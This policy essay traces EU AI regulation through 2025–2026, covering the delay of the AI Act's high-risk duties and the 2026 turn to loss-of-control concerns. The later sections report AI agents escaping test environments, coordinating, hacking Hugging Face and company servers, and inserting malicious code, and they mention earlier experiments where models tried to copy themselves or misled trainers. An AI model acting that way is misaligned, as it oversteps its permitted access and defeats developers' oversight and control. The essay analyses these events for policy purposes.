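France and India hosted the AI Action Summit, the next full summit after Bletchley, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron turned the subject from safety to investment, and compared his plans for AI with the rapid rebuilding of Notre-Dame (Hallam, 2025, *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*). He said of regulation that "we will simplify", because Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world" (Gulf Times, *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, made the same promise for the EU. By "the rest of the world", Macron must have meant the United States, where Donald Trump had just repealed his predecessor's order on AI safety, because China had had binding rules on chatbots since 2023.

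Macron's envoy for the summit, Anne Bouverot, made safety one of five themes and left loss of control off the agenda. She said beforehand that there was "no evidence of that risk today", and that the Bletchley summit had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment". Her first remark was too strong, because two months earlier researchers had published experiments in which models tried to copy themselves to another server or misled the people training them. This evidence was weak, since the situations were artificial and the attempts failed.

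Von der Leyen announced €200 billion of investment. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it, and the EU aimed to add €50 billion, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the total an investment fund, which makes it sound like public money. Von der Leyen defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules for 450 million people instead of 27 national ones, then said that "we have to cut red tape". Most of her speech was about computing power, data and capital. If those were what European companies lacked, postponing rules on hiring software would do little to help them catch up.

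Ursula von der Leyen, who had read out the extinction warning in 2023, mentioned neither extinction nor discrimination in Paris. According to RUSI, the organisers relegated discussion of a new international report on AI safety to a back room, and there was notably little talk of current harms. If warnings of extinction had been crowding out concern about biased decisions, that concern should have received more attention at a summit without them, but the attention went to investment. One summit can't settle the matter, but it suggests that economic growth competes with both kinds of harm for leaders' attention.

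### The AI liability directive

On 11 February, the day von der Leyen spoke in Paris, the Commission adopted a work programme in which it planned to withdraw its AI liability directive. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, and that this had probably influenced what the system did, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's behaviour unless the company disproved it.

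In 2022 the Commission gave the example of a person who suffers discrimination in a recruitment process that uses AI. Such a person usually cannot inspect the software, so the disclosure rule would have mattered more to her than the presumption.

The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on the text. Many governments were unenthusiastic, but Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in Parliament, was still working on it and opposed the withdrawal. The timing fits the promises in Paris but doesn't prove that they caused the withdrawal.

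A revised product liability directive, which covers software, fills only part of the gap. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A woman rejected by hiring software because of her sex cannot claim under it unless the rejection has made her ill.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission had two arguments for the Digital Omnibus on AI, its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act. Niestadt (2026) sets out both in a briefing of the same name for members of the European Parliament.

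The first was that the Act could not work on time. Providers of high-risk systems were supposed to follow technical standards that turn duties such as "use good enough data" into tests an engineer can run. The standards were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that certify products. Companies would have had to comply with rules before the details were written and, in some countries, before there was a regulator to oversee them.

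The second argument was cost. The Commission estimated that its amendments would save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this, €222.75 million, would come from dropping the duty to make sure staff understand AI. Postponing the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". That fairly describes letting certification bodies apply once instead of twice, but not the delay, which leaves job applicants and borrowers without a protection they had been promised. An assessment could have compared their losses with the companies' savings. Whether the savings justify the delay depends on how many wrongful rejections the duties would have prevented, which the Commission did not try to estimate. If the duties would have prevented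 100,000 during the 16 months (an invented number), and the estimated saving covers the whole period, companies would save between €680 and €2,040 for each person wrongly rejected.

Larger business groups wanted the delay. In the consultation, small companies mostly asked for guidance and support rather than changes to the law, although officials often defend simplification on their behalf.

### What Parliament and the governments changed

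The Commission had proposed flexible start dates. The duties on hiring and credit software would have started six months after it confirmed that standards or other aids were ready, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The duties on AI in products would have started twelve months after that confirmation, or on 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Parliament and the Council made the backstops the fixed start dates, as CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked. Fixed dates make planning easier and stop the Commission from deciding alone when a law begins, but they rule out an early start. If the standards had been ready on 1 January 2027, the Commission's version would have protected job applicants from July of that year, five months before the fixed date.

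On other points the legislators were stricter than the Commission. The Commission had wanted to exempt providers from registering a system in the EU database when they themselves judge that it is not high-risk, but Parliament and the Council kept a simplified form of registration. They also kept a weaker duty to support staff in learning about AI, and added the ban on AI-made sexual images.

Parliament's committees backed their version by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, so the delay had support well beyond the business-friendly parties. The main dispute was apparently over machinery. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, talks failed in late April, then negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours, exempting machinery from double regulation after German lobbying. Under the European Union's final text, the Commission must write equivalent requirements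 into the separate law on machinery by August 2028. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, and the EU published the law on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules had been due to apply.

### The timetable before and after

The table shows the main dates. The fines are maximums, and for large companies the higher of the two figures applies.

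| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | €15 million or 3% |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | As above |
| Ban on AI-made sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
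| High-risk duties: hiring, credit, benefits, policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties: AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

Under the original timetable, the Commission's powers over OpenAI and the duties on hiring software would have begun on the same day. The hiring duties now begin 16 months after the Commission's powers. The fines are the same for both, so legislators did not treat a breach of the high-risk duties as less serious.

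The delay permanently exempts some systems. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The amending law makes clear that one unit sold before the duties begin exempts every later unit of the same model. Suppose the firm in Lyon whose software marked Claire down for her career gap releases a new version in November 2027. It can still sell that version to new customers in 2029 without ever meeting the high-risk duties. Under the old date, only versions released before August 2026 would have been exempt.

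Hiring software changes often, which limits the harm from exempting older systems. If the firm replaces the underlying model, that is probably a significant change, and the duties then apply in full. A benefits office may keep the same software for a decade, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

### Did anyone choose this order?

Nobody involved seems to have argued that regulating frontier models should come before addressing discrimination. The 2024 Act already had the duties on general-purpose models apply a year before the high-risk duties, because legislators correctly expected them to be quicker to set up. Thirteen experts wrote the code of practice in under a year, and a single authority, the Commission, enforces the rules. The high-risk duties needed supervisors in 27 countries and standards from the European standards bodies,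 which missed the Commission's deadline of April 2025.

Technical problems explain why the EU had difficulty in 2026, but they explain less well why it responded by postponing the duties until December 2027. The Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards don't arrive, though according to the amending law those were late too. Some of the postponed duties hardly need a standard. An employer doesn't need one to tell an applicant that software will score her CV. Officials could reply that the employer must first know whether the software counts as high-risk, and that the Commission's guidelines on this, due in February 2026, were also late. That would justify waiting for the guidelines, but they need not take until December 2027.

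Economic aims presumably made the longer delay attractive, but on their own they would probably have led the EU to postpone the rules on general-purpose models too. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that it did not. A likely reason is that the heaviest of those rules affect a handful of companies, most of them American, while the high-risk duties affect thousands of European banks, employers and software firms. Delaying the high-risk duties therefore cuts costs for European business far more than sparing OpenAI would. Many people need protection from discrimination because so many businesses use software to make decisions about them. On this reading, the EU gave that protection lower priority because the rules would affect all those businesses.

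### The objections

Some critics opposed any reopening of the AI Act, while others accepted parts of the proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, the end of registration and the weaker duty on staff training. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the data protection authorities supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply but opposed the changes to registration and training.

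The critics did fairly well on registration and partly won on training, but they lost on the dates, which matter more to most people affected by these systems.

They were also uneasy about letting more companies use sensitive personal data to check AI systems for discrimination, although this may help reduce it. To find out whether its software turns down more applicants from one ethnic group, a bank needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, but data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Act already made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission wanted to extend it to the companies that use those systems and to all other AI systems and models, and BEUC feared that sensitive data would spread. Organisations can hold such data without needing it, as the Dutch tax office did with its records of second nationalities.

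The final text is a reasonable compromise. A company may use the data only when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and only if artificial or anonymised data would not work. It may not pass the data on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. This exception was not delayed until December 2027, so a company can start testing now. But outside the high-risk duties, the new article does not require it to.

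### What the Fundamental Rights Agency found

The strongest evidence about the companies comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published two weeks after the Commission's proposal. Researchers interviewed people who develop, sell, use or study AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. None of the providers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias.

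According to the agency's press release, *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025), providers generally knew that their systems could violate privacy or discriminate, but often missed risks to other rights. For example, companies that sell software for assessing children's reading often did not consider the right to education. Many providers relied on a person to catch mistakes, though that person may simply trust the software.

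The agency also worried about how companies will classify their systems. The Act exempts a system in a sensitive area if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The provider itself judges whether the system meets these conditions. One example is software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help officials work out where he comes from. The provider may call this preparatory because an official makes the decision. But if the software misidentifies his dialect and the official relies on the result, he may lose his claim. In some interviews, people working with the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

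The dispute over registration mattered because, without an entry in the database, a regulator might never learn that a provider had exempted itself. In asylum and policing, however, the public will see much less of these entries than in other areas.

The study rests on only 38 interviews in five countries, so it can't show how common these failings are across the EU. The interviews also ended in early 2025, well before the duties were due and before the Commission had issued much guidance. A defender of the delay could cite the findings as proof that companies needed more time, but companies that have not started because nobody requires them to may put off the work for another 16 months. The delay also does not benefit the companies of several interviewees, who thought the Act would help them build better systems and stop careless competitors from undercutting them.

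Sirpa Rautio, the agency's director, welcomed simplification, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights", and urged companies and governments to prepare whatever happened to the dates. The Commission's position, repeated in the amending law, is that the changes do not reduce the Act's level of protection. This is largely true for new hiring systems sold in 2028, but the changes do reduce protection for people who apply for jobs in 2027 and for anyone assessed by an exempted older system after that.

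### What applies until December 2027

Borrowers have the best protection in the meantime. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, ruling that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled that an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. Since November 2026, new consumer credit rules have also let borrowers ask for a human to review an automated assessment, though these rules do not cover mortgages, Vestager's favourite example.

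Job applicants can use equality law, which bans hiring discrimination based on sex, ethnicity, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none, but those facts are hard to get. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview, sought the right to know whether the company had hired someone else. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no such right, though a judge could count the company's silence against it.

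Benefit claimants can rely on the law that the Dutch authority used against the tax office. The law also requires an organisation to assess the risks before it uses software to make serious decisions about people. But that duty falls on the benefits office, bank or employer using the software, and the company that built it may know far more about its faults.

Equality bodies, the public agencies that help victims of discrimination, should be able to investigate more cases, because EU countries had until June 2026 to give them adequate resources and powers of inquiry. The AI Act also entitles the bodies that enforce equality law to see the documents that companies must keep about high-risk systems. The amending law requires these bodies to request the documents from the national AI supervisor, but companies that sell hiring software do not have to write the documents until December 2027.

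## Loss of control in 2026: Virkkunen, von der Leyen and the Dublin summit

In late August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU saw loss of control of AI as one of the most serious security risks. The delay to the rules on hiring and credit software had taken effect four weeks earlier. In September Ursula von der Leyen backed calls to slow down the most capable models, and in November the leaders of the member states discussed AI in depth for the first time.

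They were reacting to several incidents. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing in closed environments escaped, coordinated with one another, and broke into Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own servers, according to Fernández-Macías' *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (2026). Anthropic's models had also been involved in hacking incidents.

### From misuse to loss of control

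Earlier in the summer, von der Leyen and Virkkunen had talked about AI mainly as something that Europe might lose access to or that attackers might use against it. In June, von der Leyen had lunch with G7 leaders and the heads of technology companies. The American government had just ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its most advanced models, and the company had disabled them for everyone in response. According to tportal's *U zajedničkom je interesu SAD-a i EU-a korištenje najboljih AI modela*, she said it was in the interest of both the US and the EU that Europeans could use the best models safely. She also pointed out that people test aircraft before takeoff. The AI Act is less strict than this comparison suggests, because it doesn't require official approval before a general-purpose model is released, as aviation rules do before an airliner carries passengers.

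In July, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI can find a way to attack a piece of software within minutes or hours, for a fraction of what human experts cost. A major vulnerability can sell for over €1 million on the grey market. A gang that expects to extort €200,000 from a small hospital will not pay €1 million for a way in, but it may well pay €2,000 for computing time to find one (the €200,000 and €2,000 are invented figures). Cheaper attacks would therefore endanger many organisations that were previously not worth the cost of attacking.

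An attacker who uses a model like this has full control of it. But nobody had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, even though the break-in may have looked like ordinary hacking to the victim. By late August Virkkunen was also talking about the problem of agents doing things nobody had told them to do.

News reports differ on how strongly she put it. Cakirtekin (2026), writing in English for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reported that the EU considers loss of control one of the most serious security risks. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkması ciddi güvenlik riski oluşturuyor* makes the stronger claim that it is the most serious security threat from AI. Anadolu Agency's *AB, yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkmasını ciddi güvenlik riski görüyor* contains both statements. They are compatible because loss of control can be the worst security threat from AI and still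 be one of several serious threats to the EU, along with others such as a Russian attack.

On either wording, Virkkunen was comparing loss of control with other security risks. Biased hiring is not a security risk in the ordinary sense, so an official could agree with her and still rank discrimination first, as Margrethe Vestager had done. Virkkunen also said she would not call herself afraid, and described loss of control as a risk that the EU had taken into account and must continue to consider.

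She also claimed that the AI Act provides safeguards against hostile actors who want to use AI to do harm. *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says* (Borak, 2026) reported the claim and noted that it came after news of Russia using autonomous AI in deadly drone attacks. The Act can help when an enemy wants to steal or misuse a model from a company that sells in Europe, because the company must protect the model and reduce its systemic risks. But it can do nothing about a model that the Russian army has built for itself. A drone that kills the people its operators want dead is also not out of control, even if humans are barely involved in each attack.

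Borak dates the remarks to Monday 24 August, a day earlier than Anadolu does. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information that Monday, so the Commission started using its new powers over general-purpose models at about the time Virkkunen was explaining their purpose.

### Von der Leyen's call to slow down

In her State of the Union address on 16 September, von der Leyen named AI and climate change as the two issues that would decide Europe's future security and prosperity. She had read out the extinction warning in her 2023 address. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she based her argument on hacking. She told Parliament that the models in development would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that adversaries would soon have them.

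She then turned to self-improving models, which help to build more capable versions of themselves. The danger is partly that testers could have too little time. If people need a year to build each new version, testers have about a year to examine the last one. But if the model does most of the work and each new version takes a month, testers may still be examining the first version when the fifth comes out, and each version will have helped build the next. Von der Leyen treated the agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code as an early sign of worse to come.

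Reuters reported that she had backed calls for a "pause", but the words it quotes are milder. She said that company heads considered it "time to slow down on the self-recursive models" and wanted "to pace the frontier". Both phrases imply that development would continue at a slower pace, which she did not specify.

Neither Virkkunen nor von der Leyen mentions extinction in the remarks these reports quote. The most dramatic prediction in *Weniger Tempo bei KI*, a report by the German news agency dpa in the Rhein-Zeitung, comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Humanity would survive such a catastrophe. Von der Leyen was therefore warning of a smaller danger than in 2023, and she had much better evidence for it.

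OpenAI lost control of some agents for a time and then regained it. For AI to kill everyone, systems would presumably have to permanently prevent people from regaining control, while governments and companies did everything they could to stop them. The summer's incidents make an initial loss of control more credible, but they are little evidence of whether AI could do the rest.

They do not even show that the agents wanted to escape. Fernández-Macías, who opposes talk of machine rebellion, argues that the agents had no goals of their own and broke out to complete the tasks they had been given. He concludes that responsibility lies with the people who set the goals. He is right about responsibility, but his argument is not very reassuring about safety, because agents that break out to finish a task are still out of control. Similarly, if an assistant told to get a contract signed by Friday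 forges the signature, he has served his manager's goal, but she still has a serious problem.

### How good the reasons were

The incidents were von der Leyen's strongest reason. OpenAI had admitted its own failure, which is more convincing than a forecast from a company that benefits if people believe it.

She again relied on the heads of the AI companies, although 73 scientists had criticised her for doing so ten months earlier. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. Amodei had called for slower development the week before, with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman. An executive who warns that his product is dangerous has less obvious reasons to exaggerate than one who says it will soon reason like a human, but he may still have some, since warning of danger also promotes the product as powerful, and a company in the lead can gain from a slowdown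 that applies to everybody. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had less to gain when he resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence.

Her third reason, hostile states, supports a slowdown only if those states steal or copy Western models. In that case, slower progress in California gives European hospitals and power companies more time to repair their software before the attacks begin. If hostile states build their own models, a slowdown in the West helps them catch up. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that some American officials and technology executives make this argument about China. Von der Leyen said that adversaries would "soon" have such models but apparently did not say how they would get them.

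Il Foglio's *Just as in space, Europe is also capable of defending itself* (2026) describes a shift in Europe's priorities from an ethical concern with keeping people at the centre of AI to defence against a direct danger. That fits the warnings fairly well, but von der Leyen also expressed the ethical concern in her address, saying that Europe wanted AI that supports people without replacing them. The accounts of her AI passage do not mention discrimination, which was also missing from her 2023 warning.

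### Pacing without a pause

Vestager had rejected the six-month pause in 2023 because nobody could enforce it. Von der Leyen's position was consistent with that, since she asked for something looser and wanted the companies to do it themselves. The politics had also changed by 2026. Outsiders had called for the 2023 pause, and the heads of the three leading laboratories had not signed their letter, but some of those men were now asking for a slowdown.

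Their support makes a slowdown easier to start but does not resolve Vestager's objection. Somebody would still have to check that companies were complying, because any company that suspected a rival of cheating would have a reason to speed up again.

Von der Leyen included verification in the work she planned with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners. But most of the laboratories that would need checking are in the United States, where Donald Trump had dismissed the alarm about AI as a "sick conspiracy". Without his government's help, European inspectors could enter an American data centre only if the company let them in. They could learn something from the documents companies must give the AI Office, but a firm secretly training a new model would be unlikely to describe it there.

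The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a list of quotations and commitments from the address, includes a pledge to bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". It does not specify what that support could be.

One option is for the Commission, which enforces EU competition law, to explain which kinds of cooperation on safety it would accept. The law forbids agreements between competitors that limit production or technical development, and a promise among rivals to improve their models more slowly could fall under that ban. The law exempts agreements that benefit consumers enough, but a company's lawyers will hesitate to rely on the exemption when the fine can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Guidance would cost very little and would not need a new law, but it would need careful limits, because companies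 might be tempted to use it to delay cheap models as well as dangerous ones.

### Is the AI Act adequate?

On 9 October Virkkunen said that the AI Act could deal with rogue agents. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) uses the words "perfectly adequate" to paraphrase her view of the rules. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reports a more modest claim and adds that regulators were scrutinising the leading companies' safety measures.

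Her view has considerable merit. Companies that follow the code of practice must assess loss of control for every model above the threshold, but need not do the same for discrimination. The Commission can now also restrict such a model's access to the market, a power that British ministers lack.

The Act is weakest at the stage when the Hugging Face incident happened. OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market. The code of practice partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to assess a model before they release it. Lawyers can also argue about how far the duties on general-purpose models apply during development. The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market cannot stop agents that have already escaped from a laboratory onto the internet, but it does give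 the Commission some influence beforehand, because a company that plans to sell in Europe has a reason to answer its questions.

In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Fortunato (2026) objects that the Act's checks apply to single models, while the danger in this case came from about 1,200 agents acting together. He compares this with bank regulation before the financial crisis, when supervisors checked individual banks and missed the risk in the whole system.

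Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a way to send messages out of its test environment. A company that tests ten agents has only about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. With 1,200 agents working independently, the chance that at least one discovers it is about 70%:

$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70$$

If the agents can communicate, one that succeeds can share its method with the other 1,199. A model could therefore pass an honestly run test with a few agents and still fail badly when a company runs many copies of it.

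This is a stronger objection to how companies test than to the Act itself. The code already requires companies to assess loss of control, and a company that plans to run thousands of copies can hardly do that properly by testing ten. The AI Office could say so without waiting for Parliament.

Fortunato also argues that liability law is designed for one actor, one action and one harm, and so has trouble with damage that results from thousands of small interactions. That would be a problem if agents from five companies had jointly caused the damage. It matters less in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI had set the agents their tasks and was running them. His remaining worry is harder for any law to address. A firm usually has a sensible reason each time it hands another task to an agent, and breaks no rule by doing so, but after a hundred such decisions its managers may still be formally in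 charge without knowing how to do the work themselves.

Virkkunen's claim is also hard to reconcile with von der Leyen's address. If European law were fully adequate, there would be less reason to ask for slower development. Virkkunen probably meant the narrower claim that the EU doesn't need a new law. She had a political reason to say so, since the institutions had just spent months amending the Act and probably few of them wanted to reopen it. But a law that grants the right powers can still fail if 36 people have to evaluate all the models.

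### Fewer burdens and more warnings

Von der Leyen combined her warning about AI with a promise to cut regulation. According to von der Leyen (2026), in *State of the Union 2026 Address*, the Commission's twelve simplification packages were reducing administrative costs by around €17 billion a year. She wanted national governments to join in with a pact against "gold-plating", meaning extra requirements that they add to EU rules. She also called kickstarting the economy "our number one priority", a phrase she had used in 2023 for making sure that AI developed responsibly. (Politicians can have several number one priorities, so this proves little by itself.)

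The cuts barely overlap with the warning, so they are weak evidence of hypocrisy. On the Commission's own estimate, the savings from its changes to the AI Act amount to at most about 2.5% of the €17 billion, and the changes kept the duties on the most capable models. An official can consistently want less paperwork for banks and closer supervision of OpenAI. Job applicants and borrowers have stronger grounds for complaint, because the Commission relieved employers and banks of duties for another 16 months and then omitted the risks to applicants and borrowers when it described the dangers of AI.

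Help Net Security makes the simpler criticism that von der Leyen answered an alarming threat with "partnerships and a meeting". She did not say what a model would have to do for the Commission to keep it off the market. The omission is conspicuous after her comparison with aircraft in June, because aviation inspectors know in advance which faults will ground a plane. Without such limits, the Commission would have to decide during a crisis what is intolerable, while the company insisted that the problem was under control.

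### The leaders in Dublin

The European Council, where national leaders set the EU's general direction without passing laws, met informally in Dublin on 13 November. It heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral. The leaders discussed how Europe could build up its AI industry while making sure the technology develops responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026).

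In The Brussels Times' report, von der Leyen spoke about industry. She said that 37% of EU businesses had used AI in 2025, and 66% in Finland. She had appointed Jim Snabe as special envoy for industrial AI, and the EU was mobilising around €30 billion for seven gigafactories. "Tech sovereignty", or less dependence on foreign technology, would need at least €500 billion of investment, and the Commission would propose how to finance it.

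The table sets these plans beside the pledges from September.

| Plan | Date or sum announced |
|---|---|
| Meeting with the main frontier laboratories | None |
| Work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluating models and early warning | None |
| Industrial AI in five sectors, including health, transport and defence | First results due in late November 2026 |
| Seven AI gigafactories | Around €30 billion |
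| Tech sovereignty | At least €500 billion needed, with a financing proposal to follow |

The plans to make AI safer have no dates or sums of money attached, unlike the plans to use and build it. This is partly because computers cost much more than meetings, but evaluators would also cost little by comparison. If one evaluator costs €150,000 a year (an invented figure), 1% of the gigafactory money would pay for 2,000 of them for a year, if the Commission could find that many qualified people.

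If the share of businesses using AI rises quickly, many more employers and banks may be scoring people with software before the EU's postponed protections for those people begin in December 2027.

The investment does have a security argument. Il Foglio mentions reports that defenders used a Chinese model against the attack on Hugging Face, and worries about relying on a country that is not a democracy. Europe cannot count on American models either, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June. Von der Leyen said in September that Europe needed its own AI capabilities, particularly for national security. In the same address she said that Europe did not have to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025, when she considered European AI essential to independence. Her two statements are consistent only if Europe can defend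 itself with less than the best models, which may not be possible against a hacker who has the best one.

Europe's interest in a slowdown is just as complicated, because it depends on which companies have to slow down. Suppose a European laboratory is a year behind the American leaders. If only the leaders slow to half speed, the European laboratory gains six months on them every year and catches up after two years. If everyone slows to half speed, it needs two years to reach where the leaders are today. A European company such as Mistral could therefore see a slowdown as a safety measure, an opportunity or a way for its rivals to stay ahead, depending on whom it covers. Von der Leyen spoke of slowing the most advanced laboratories, which would suit Mistral, but a rule based on computing power would also bind Mistral once it trained a large enough model.

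António Costa, who chairs the European Council, announced that the leaders would discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium. The effects of AI on societies will be the main theme of a Social Summit later that year, according to The Brussels Times. The newspaper's account of the Dublin meeting does not mention von der Leyen's promised talks with the laboratories.
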